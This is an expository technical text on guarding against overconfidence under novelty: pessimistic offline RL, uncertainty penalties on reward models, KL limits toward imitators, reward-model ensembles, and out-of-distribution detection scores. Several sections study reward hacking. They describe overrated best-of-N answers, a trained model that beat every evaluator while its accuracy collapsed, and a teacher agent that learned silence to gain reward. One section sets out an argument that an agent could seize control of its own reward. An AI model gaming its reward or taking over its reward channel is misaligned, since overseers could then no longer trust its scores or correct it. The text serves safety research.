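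Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent largely escapes this criticism because its world-models can represent any event that a suitable program can recognise, but an agent that real computers could run does not escape it. Lehman and colleagues suggest learning from evolution, in which many different organisms arise and the environment eliminates those that cannot cope. Some organisms produced this way can cope with new environments, as zebra mussels from Europe did when they thrived in the North American Great Lakes. But the process depends on most variants failing, and a safeguard against a first catastrophe cannot work that way unless the failures happen somewhere harmless.

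An agent can also expand its model of the world when it meets something new. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that discovers states it did not know existed and gives them uninformative starting values. Its learning method favours actions whose results are uncertain, and its total loss is comparable to that of methods that know all the states from the start. This suits tasks where the agent can try again after a mistake. If one mistake could be final, the agent has to be cautious before it reaches the unknown state, while its model still lacks that state.

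## Adding pessimism to trained models

Cohen and Hutter's ideal agent takes the worst case over a huge collection of world-models, which no real computer can do. Engineers can apply a simpler form of pessimism to models that they have already trained. For each option $y$, they estimate its value $\hat r(y)$ and the uncertainty of that estimate, $\sigma(y)$. The system then picks the option with the highest

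$$\hat r(y) - \lambda\,\sigma(y)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is maximin with a separate range for each option. If the true value lies within $\lambda\sigma(y)$ of the estimate, the penalised score is the lowest value the option could have.

Suppose a language model writes three answers to a question. A reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then scores them.

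| Answer | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Second | 7.4 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Third | 9.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

Without a penalty, the system picks the third answer. With the full uncertainty subtracted, it picks the second, as it does for any $\lambda$ between 0.68 and 2. Above 2, it picks the first answer, which has the lowest estimate but the lowest uncertainty.

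### Why the highest estimate is often too high

Suppose a system has to choose one of ten actions using a fixed record of past trials. The result of each trial is the action's true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The record has 100 trials of each of nine actions, which all have a true value of 0, and one trial of the tenth, whose true value is −0.5. The averages for the nine are typically off by 0.1, and the single result for the tenth is typically off by 1. A system that takes the highest average picks the tenth action, the worst one, about 26% of the time. If it first subtracts twice the typical error from each average, it picks the tenth less than 1% of the time.

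Each of these averages is unbiased, but choosing the highest one causes the error, because an action with little data is more likely to have an average far above its true value. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, since the choice and the errors depend on the same data. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, such as medical records, and cannot experiment. An agent that can experiment may benefit from favouring uncertain actions, because it soon finds out how good they are. Many algorithms for such agents therefore add a bonus for uncertainty, which Jin and colleagues replace with a penalty in the offline setting.

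The algorithm works backwards from the last step of a task. At each step, it estimates each action's value as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$, and picks the action with the highest remaining value. Applying the penalty at every step keeps an overestimate from spreading to earlier steps.

For a single step, the guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $\mu$ be the true values, $\hat\mu$ the estimates, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the action chosen. If no estimate is off by more than its penalty, then

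$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; \mu(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalised score. The agent therefore loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best action, however uncertain the other actions are. Over many steps, these losses add up along the path that the best policy would take. In the earlier example, the system loses at most 1 if the second answer is really the best, but it could lose up to 6 if the third is, because the data contains so little information about that answer.

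The guarantee requires that the penalty, with high probability, exceed the error for every state and action at once, and that the data come from the environment in which the agent will act. Jin and colleagues construct such a penalty for environments with a known linear structure and prove that no other method could do much better for these environments in the worst case. For a large neural network, engineers usually have only an estimate of the uncertainty, which may be too low on exactly the inputs that are new. If the environment changes after data collection, the second requirement fails.

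It is also unclear how strong the penalty should be. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an answer for language models that developers train to maximise a reward model's score. Such training often subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, the model as it was before this training. If the uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the pessimistic reward is

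$$\hat r - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

A lower $\beta$ lets the model move further from the base model, so the penalty has to be larger. If the uncertainties in the example are standard deviations, $\beta = 1$ lowers the third answer's score to 4.6, and the second answer has the highest score. With $\beta = 5$, the third answer has the highest score, at 8.2. The formula removes the need to tune $\lambda$, but it still needs an accurate $\sigma$.

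### Caution in best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers to the same prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger $N$ raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also of finding a bad one that the reward model overrates. As $N$ grows, accuracy often rises at first and then falls. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

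*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a statistical lower bound on the reward to make this choice. It proves that the loss compared with the best choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead trains a second network to estimate how unfamiliar each answer is.

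Their method, which they call caution, reverses a technique that rewards exploring agents for reaching states they cannot predict. They freeze the reward model and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes partway through processing an answer. They train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce these activations on answers that the language model wrote to a set of training questions. Its error should be small on similar answers and large on unusual ones, so they use the squared error as $\sigma(y)$. Training the predictor requires questions but no human ratings, and checking an answer takes about as much computation as scoring it with the reward model.

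Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and $N$ from 1 to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, which they used as a test outside mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

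| Method | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline. The gains of 4.2% and 15.5% that Yu and colleagues report are relative, and the second compares caution's best result with the reward model's result at $N = 512$. When both use 512 answers, the gain is 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also describe accuracy as rising steadily with $N$, but it ended 1.5 points below its peak.

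On the two unfamiliar sets, the penalty alone did better than the combination. Using the penalty alone means ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer. On BIG-Bench Hard with 512 answers, this was right twice as often as the combined score. These results are better evidence for discarding a bad reward model than for subtracting a penalty from its scores. But a developer who didn't know that the reward model had failed would have no reason to discard it.

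Yu and colleagues also varied the weight of the penalty on GSM8K, from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone). With 512 answers, accuracy was 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The paper lists the weight as 0.2, but its main result of 81.1% is much closer to the accuracy at 0.8. A developer who chose 0.2 might therefore get little of the reported benefit.

The predictor's training target also mattered. When it had to match the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones but gave slightly lower final accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger predictors reproducing the activations even for unusual answers, which makes those answers harder to detect.

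Part of the improvement came from formatting, because many answers reached the right number but didn't put it in the form the test required. In one example, the reward model ranked a long solution first out of 1,000 answers, even though it contained a mistake and ignored the required form. With the penalty, that solution fell to 996th place. For another question, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. But the penalty depends only on whether an answer is typical, so if the language model usually makes the same mistake, answers with that mistake are penalised less than correct ones.

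The paper's theoretical result has a related limitation. The paper proves that caution beats ordinary best-of-N, by a margin that grows with $N$, in a simplified setting where the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and can be wrong about all others. The proof assumes that unfamiliar features have no effect on an answer's true quality, so it does not cover answers that are good because they do something new. Yu and colleagues expect caution to help with safety too, but all their experiments used questions with a single correct answer.

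### Limiting how far a system moves from its base model

Developers can limit how much more likely any answer becomes than it was under the base model, instead of estimating each answer's uncertainty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why ordinary best-of-N lacks such a limit. Suppose a reward model correctly gives almost every answer a reward of 0.5, but gives a reward of 1 to one worthless answer that the base model writes 1% of the time. The reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers is only 0.01, but best-of-N picks the worthless answer whenever it appears, which happens 63% of the time with 100 answers and more than 99% with 500.

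Huang and colleagues' method picks each answer with probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

where $c$ is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the worthless answer's probability rises from 1% to about 6%, and drawing more answers doesn't raise it further. The method keeps the loss below a fixed bound however large $N$ becomes, though accuracy can still fall if it starts out better than the bound requires. The best $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and on how often the base model writes good answers, and developers may know neither.

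The limit also applies to good answers. If the rare answer in the example deserved a reward of 1, the system would still pick it only 6% of the time. Yu and colleagues call the method overly conservative for this reason. They note that its accuracy holds steady as $N$ grows but rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$. A penalty set separately for each answer can distinguish two equally rare answers, but only if the uncertainty estimate is good enough.

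### Why staying close to an imitator may not help

Limiting how far a trained model departs from its base model protects people only if the base model would rarely do anything harmful. A base model is usually an imitator, trained to predict what people would write or do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to an imitator may give little protection in new situations, even if the people it imitates would never cause harm.

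An agent can be close to the imitator but far from the person it imitates. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator, trained on limited data, gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does something the person never does. Even an agent that always takes the action has a divergence of only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator.

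The theorem uses the same device as Cohen and Hutter's safety proof: it gives a hypothesis a twin that differs from it only after an event $E$ that has never happened. Here, the hypotheses describe the person's behaviour, and each twin predicts that after $E$ the person will do whatever earns the agent the most reward. If describing the change takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the twin keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. An agent can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking after $E$ with a total KL divergence of at most about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

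This is dangerous if the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designers want. For example, an agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it. The twin made Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent cautious because the agent assumed the worst. An ordinary imitator averages over its hypotheses instead, so the twin gives bad behaviour enough probability for a reward-seeking agent to exploit.

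More training data helps very little. It makes simple events less likely to be new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. Replacing KL divergence with another measure of closeness can be worse. If designers limit total variation distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even when the imitation is perfect.

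Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student in a conversation, and they trained an agent, with Mixtral as its base model, to play the teacher. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent's reward depended on those scores. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats.

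The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to send empty replies too. These counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

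A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce a pattern that the model imitating people would produce in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model that imitates them. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, silence was about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A limit that is small per token can therefore allow a complete change of behaviour over a long conversation.

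The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using a small KL budget to switch to silence, a simple behaviour that people would rarely show but not a catastrophic one. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the full failure.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose keeping the agent close to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about the person. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another 60% and 40%, the imitator uses 60% and 10% and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so an agent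 that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

### When several models make the same mistake

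Engineers already use ensembles of reward models to guard against reward hacking. They may average the scores, take the lowest one, or treat disagreement between the models as uncertainty and penalize it. All three methods work best when the models make different mistakes.

Suppose each of $k$ reward models has a typical error of 1, and any two have errors with a correlation of $\rho$. The typical error of their average is then

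$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

If each member of an ensemble is typically off by 1, the average of ten members with independent errors is typically off by 0.32. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, this rises to 0.74, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.71. Correlation is a worse problem for penalties based on disagreement, because disagreement reflects only the part of the error that members don't share. With a correlation of 0.9, the average of ten members is typically off by 0.95, but their scores typically spread by only about 0.32, so a penalty based on that spread would be far too small. The same arithmetic applies to ensembles of guard models, the classifiers that check whether a conversation is safe.

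Early experiments gave mixed results. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles were effective against reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preferences instead of the synthetic ones in the earlier work, reached a more cautious conclusion. It examined several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. Ensembles tend to do better when their members already differ before developers train them as reward models, but building such members takes more computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes how developers have tried to save computation by giving one shared network several output layers or by adding small trainable modules to it. The modules worked better against reward hacking. Members that share most of a network are likely to share many of its errors.

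*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close to the true reward on the base model's answers, improvements in its score carry over to the true reward. It also derives how quickly averaging more reward models brings the score closer to the true reward. But averaging cannot remove an error that every model makes, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that judges with related training data and similar architectures can share the errors that optimisation finds. The paper also cites a result that how often all the models fail together, which is what a developer most needs to know, cannot be worked out from correlations between pairs of them.

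*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a language model on GSM8K with a reward based on judgments of its solutions. When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy improved and later collapsed. When several models judged them, the combined reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model appeared to have found strategies that worked on all the evaluators. The paper compares this to polling a group of people, which reduces random noise but cannot remove a bias they all share.

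## Computing how unfamiliar an input is

Many safeguards depend on an estimate of how unfamiliar an input is. Narasimhan and colleagues' abstention rule adds this estimate to the model's uncertainty about its answer, and Yu and colleagues' method subtracts it from a reward. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for measuring unfamiliarity, mostly for image classifiers. Most of these scores reuse numbers the classifier already computes.

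A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the previous one into new numbers, called activations. The activations just before the last layer form a list $h(x)$, often a few thousand numbers long, which acts as the network's summary of the input. The last layer turns this summary into one score for each class, called a logit:

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

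The weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ come from training. The softmax function then turns the logits into class probabilities.

A network can lose information when it converts activations to logits and logits to probabilities. Different activations can produce the same logits, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score based on activations can therefore use information that is missing from the probabilities, but computing it requires access to the network's activations.

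### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest novelty score is one minus the largest class probability:

$$1 - \max_k P(k \mid x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline in 2017. It takes the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class and gives the input a higher novelty score when that probability is lower. This takes almost no extra computation and works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities. But it measures uncertainty among the known classes, so an unfamiliar object that strongly resembles one of them gets a low novelty score.

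In 2020, Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed using the energy, which depends on how large the logits are as well as on the gaps between them:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

A higher energy means a more novel input. The table shows two inputs that MSP can't tell apart.

| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0.987 | −5.0 |
| (15, 10, 10) | 0.987 | −15.0 |

The first input is more novel according to its energy score. The score relies on familiar objects containing features the network has learned to respond to strongly, which produces large logits. The maximum logit score is similar but uses only the largest logit, with its sign reversed.

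Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that energy behaves this way. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that two networks can give identical class probabilities but different energies. Suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −2 and 2. Network A uses the logits $-2x-2$ and $2x-2$. Network B uses minus half the squared distance to each centre. Both of B's logits are $x^2/2$ lower than A's, so the probabilities are the same but the energies differ by $x^2/2$.

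| Input | Top probability, both networks | Energy, network A | Energy, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | more than 0.9999 | −10.0 | 8.0 |

An input of 6 is four standard deviations from the nearest centre, and inputs near 0 are about 800 times as common as inputs near 6. Yet MSP and network A's energy both rank 6 as the most familiar of the three inputs. Only network B's energy correctly ranks it as the most novel. Training that depends only on the class probabilities does not favour network B, and the last layer of an ordinary network is linear, like network A.

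Some methods alter the activations before computing the energy. ReAct, from 2021, caps unusually high activations. Suppose a logit is the sum of three activations, (2, 2, 2) for a familiar input and (0, 0, 9) for a novel one. The familiar input's logit is 6 and the novel input's is 9. Capping each activation at 3 lowers the novel input's logit to 3 and leaves the familiar input's at 6. ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest. *COSTARR* (2025) describes SCALE as rescaling activations without removing any. These methods take little compute, but they work only if novel inputs produce the expected pattern of activations.

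### Distances between activations

A distance-based score measures how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) gives the example of a dog with cat-like fur, which can be closer in pixels to some cats than cats of different breeds are to one another. Researchers therefore usually measure distances between a model's activations instead.

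The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the activations normally vary in each direction. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues applied it to neural networks by computing the average activations $\mu_k$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how activations vary together within classes. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class average:

$$\min_k \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_k)}$$

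Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 4 and 0.25, and the only class average is at (0, 0). The point (4, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{16/4} = 2$, and the point (0, 2) has a distance of $\sqrt{4/0.25} = 4$. The second point is closer to the average in Euclidean distance but more unusual, because the second activation varies much less than the first.

Computing the class averages requires labelled training data. After one pass through that data, the developer only has to store the averages and a matrix. For ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 2,048 activations before its last layer, the matrix has about 4.2 million entries. The method assumes that every class has the same bell-shaped spread, which may be wrong. Directions in which the training data barely varies can also dominate the distance, even if they are unrelated to novelty. A 2021 variant, relative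 Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the squared distance to a single bell curve fitted to the whole training set, so variation common to all classes largely cancels out.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about shape. Statisticians used it to find outliers long before Yiyou Sun and colleagues applied it to the activations of deep networks in 2022. If $z(x)$ is the list of activations rescaled to length 1, and $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest such list from the training data, the score is

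$$\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Using a $k$ above 1 protects against stray training examples. If four training points lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, a new input at 5.1 is only 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, which may be a labelling mistake, but 4.9 from its second nearest. An input at 0.15 is 0.05 from each of its two nearest neighbours.

This score needs no labels, but the developer has to store the training activations and search them for every new input. For the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, ResNet-50's activations take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping only a sample of the activations reduces both the storage and the search time.

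Distances between activations can't recover information that the network has discarded, and Reehorst and Schniter warn that a network trained to classify may discard what a detector needs. In the parable of the tank photographs, a network that had learned to measure only brightness would give a lorry in sunshine the same activations as a Soviet tank. One alternative is contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image, such as one cropped and one recoloured, and different outputs for different images. This makes the network more likely to keep information that distinguishes one image from another.

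### Why a high likelihood doesn't make an input familiar

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs without using class labels. It assigns each input $x$ a probability density $p(x)$, often called its likelihood, so $-\log p(x)$ can serve as a novelty score. In 1994, Bishop suggested using density estimates to detect novelty. But Reehorst and Schniter note that density is hard to estimate for inputs as complex as images, and even a perfect estimate can mislead.

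If 100 independent numbers are each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their joint density is highest at the origin, where every number is 0. But their squares add up to about 100, so samples lie about 10 from the origin, and about 95% of them lie between 8.6 and 11.4 from it. The density at the origin is $e^{50}$ times the density at a distance of 10, yet samples almost never fall near the origin because the region around it has so little volume. A ball of radius 5 has only $2^{-100}$ times the volume of a ball of radius 10.

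Now suppose novel inputs come from a similar distribution with half the standard deviation. They lie at a distance of about 5 from the origin, where the log density is higher by $(10^2 - 5^2)/2 = 37.5$. A typical novel input therefore has a much higher likelihood than a typical training input, even though the model fits the training distribution exactly.

Real models can fail in this way too. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Like the novel inputs in the example, the house-number pictures vary less from one to the next.

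A typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Its score is

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big|$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over familiar inputs. In the 100-number example, this quantity has a standard deviation of about 7.1 on familiar inputs. The origin is 50 below the average, or about 7 standard deviations, and a typical novel input is 37.5 below it, or about 5. The test would flag both.

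It would miss an input whose first number is 10 and whose other numbers are all 0. That input lies 10 from the origin, so its likelihood is ordinary, although a single number that far from its mean is practically impossible. Small changes in the distribution are also hard to detect from one input. If the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.95, the mean of $-\log p(x)$ shifts by only 0.7 standard deviations. Averaging over 100 inputs increases the shift to 7 standard deviations, which is easy to detect, but doesn't show which inputs are novel.

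Another weakness of density is that it depends on how developers encode the inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If a developer stores the square of each input instead, the density becomes 5 at the first input and about 0.56 at the second. The first input now looks nine times as probable as the second, even though only the encoding has changed.

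A ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because re-encoding the input changes both by the same factor. This is one reason to use a ratio, as the conservative classifier and Narasimhan and colleagues' rule do, rather than a likelihood alone. A threshold on the training density, which Morteza and Li call the ideal detector, is the best test only if novel inputs are spread evenly over the space in which the developer measures density. However, a ratio requires a second model, of the inputs that the developer expects or fears.

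### Disagreement and example outliers

An ensemble detects novelty through disagreement between separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised ensembles of deep networks as a source of uncertainty estimates in 2017. If network $m$ of $M$ gives the class probabilities $P_m$, a common measure of disagreement is

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m P_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(P_m)$$

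where $H(P) = -\sum_k P(k)\log P(k)$ is the entropy, which is higher for less certain predictions. This measure can separate noise from lack of knowledge. If every network gives heads and tails 50% each, both terms are 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If half the networks give one class 99% and the other half give it 1%, the average prediction is again 50%, but the disagreement is 0.64.

Five networks take about five times as much compute to train and run as one. Like ensembles of reward models, they can also all give the same wrong answer to a novel input.

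Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. The developer collects images that belong to none of the known classes and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. With $K$ classes, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[-\log P(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log P(k \mid x)\Big]$$

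The first term is the usual loss on labelled examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. The second term is lowest when the classifier gives every class a probability of $1/K$ on outliers. With three classes, an outlier with logits of (5, 0, 0) has a loss of 3.35, and one with equal logits has a loss of 1.10. After this training, even MSP can be a useful novelty score, and running the classifier takes no more compute than before.

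The developer needs suitable outliers and the ability to train the model. The classifier may still be confident about novel inputs unlike the outliers it was trained on, and in Narasimhan and colleagues' experiments with a related method, badly chosen outliers made the results worse. Test results can also exaggerate the benefit if the training and test outliers share categories. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, requires the categories to be different. They overlapped in the previous version, which turned the task into ordinary classification of known kinds of object.

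### How the scores compare

Early results suggested that distances worked better than confidence. For a classifier of CIFAR-100 photographs, Morteza and Li (2022) reported an average AUROC of 75.5% for MSP, 79.6% for energy and 82.7% for Mahalanobis distance. In a later comparison on ImageNet photographs in *RankOOD* (2025), MSP did better than Mahalanobis distance, scoring 83.3% against 61.9% on novel images that are hard to detect and 90.1% against 74.7% on easier ones.

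The data and networks differed, which may account for much of the change. Zhang and colleagues also point out that some early studies, including Lee and colleagues' work on Mahalanobis distance, tuned their settings on the test images, which can make results look too good. OpenOOD sets aside separate images for tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet alone and found that no method was best on every dataset.

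*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 novelty scores on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all of them ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. The novel images came from eight collections, ranging from objects that resemble ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures.

Krumpl and colleagues ranked 21 methods from best to worst for each classifier. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15, so several other methods often outperformed it. ASH also did well, as did NNGuide, which combines the classifier's confidence with nearest-neighbour information. MSP was among the weaker methods. GRAM, a 2020 method that checks whether activations in several layers occur in unusual combinations, had an average rank of 6.54 but was more consistent than SCALE.

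The match between score and classifier accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than the choice of score (7%) or classifier (10%) alone. The kind of novel image accounted for 34%.

Some training methods that made classifiers more accurate also made novel images harder to detect. MixUp blends pairs of training images, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and the TorchVision 2 recipe uses both, together with other techniques. The table shows their effect when the novel images were wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. FPR95 is the error rate on one group of images when the threshold is set to get 95% of the other group right, so lower is better. (Papers differ on whether the familiar or the novel images are the group held at 95%.)

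| Training method | Classification accuracy | FPR95, maximum logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct went from performing much better than the maximum logit to performing worse. Krumpl and colleagues found that these training methods compress the activations and change the pattern that ReAct relies on. GRAM's AUROC, by contrast, was on average only 1.7 points lower across the 56 classifiers than on the original one. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of the same image, improved accuracy without harming detection this much. Its accuracy was 77.6%, and the average AUROC over all 21 scores was 89.7%, compared with 79.7% for CutMix. In a small test on vision transformers, a newer kind of network, scores based on distances and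 statistics of the activations also did better than methods that reshape the activations.

The study also tested whether detectors identify novel inputs or only inputs the model gets wrong. The table gives the average AUROC for telling apart the two groups in each of three pairs.

| Score | Correctly classified vs novel | Misclassified vs novel | Correctly classified vs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
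| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

MSP often fails to distinguish difficult familiar images from novel ones. GRAM separates novel images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the classifier got the familiar ones right, but it doesn't indicate which familiar images the classifier will get wrong. A system that should abstain in both situations could therefore use MSP to detect likely errors and GRAM to detect novel images, as in Narasimhan and colleagues' combined rule.

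Scores on different scales are hard to combine directly. Reehorst and Schniter convert each score to a p-value, the share of familiar inputs that look at least as novel. Suppose an input has p-values of 0.04 for energy and 0.05 for nearest-neighbour distance. Fisher's method multiplies them to get 0.002. If the scores are independent, only 1.4% of familiar inputs have a product that low. A detector allowed to flag 2% of familiar inputs would then flag this one, although neither score is enough by itself. But if the two p-values were always equal, 4.5% of familiar inputs would have a product that low, so related scores can cause more false alarms than expected. Reehorst and Schniter's own method also assumes the scores are independent, although they don't expect this to be true in practice.

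Rankings from ordinary photographs may not carry over to other fields. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compares detectors on medical images. In one of its tests, a version of Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers worked best, scoring 90.6% on similar novel images and 93.8% on very different ones. Ten other scores, including SCALE and ReAct, reached at most 62.6% on the similar images and 23.1% on the very different ones. These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, which aren't comparable with AUROC. A developer who picked a score from ImageNet results would have rejected this version of Mahalanobis distance, because in *RankOOD*'s comparison it did even worse there than the ordinary version, with an AUROC of 54.3% on the harder images.

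Newer methods have brought only small gains on the standard tests. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 87.08% for its curvature-based score across four network designs on ImageNet, 0.75 points better than the maximum logit, which needs no training data or extra computation. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its method was the only one in the top three on all four OpenOOD benchmarks, though its developers ran that comparison themselves. According to *BootOOD* (2025), scores computed from a fixed classifier often stop improving when novel objects resemble known classes.

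These benchmarks also define novelty narrowly. An image usually counts as novel only if it shows something outside the known classes, so a blurry photograph of a dog counts as familiar to a classifier that knows dogs. Zhang and colleagues found that all current methods had serious difficulty accepting such altered images while still flagging unknown objects. Whether a detector should accept them depends on the application. If blur makes the classifier unreliable, flagging the blurry dog may be right.

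### Choosing a score

The developer's access to the model and its training data rules out many of the options.

| What is available | Score to consider | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities only | MSP | Almost none |
| Logits | Energy or maximum logit | Almost none |
| Activations and unlabelled training inputs | Nearest-neighbour distance | Storing and searching training activations |
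| Activations and labelled training inputs | Mahalanobis distance or its relative version | One pass through the training data |
| Unlabelled inputs but no classifier | Typicality under a generative model, or distance in a contrastive network | Training a separate model |
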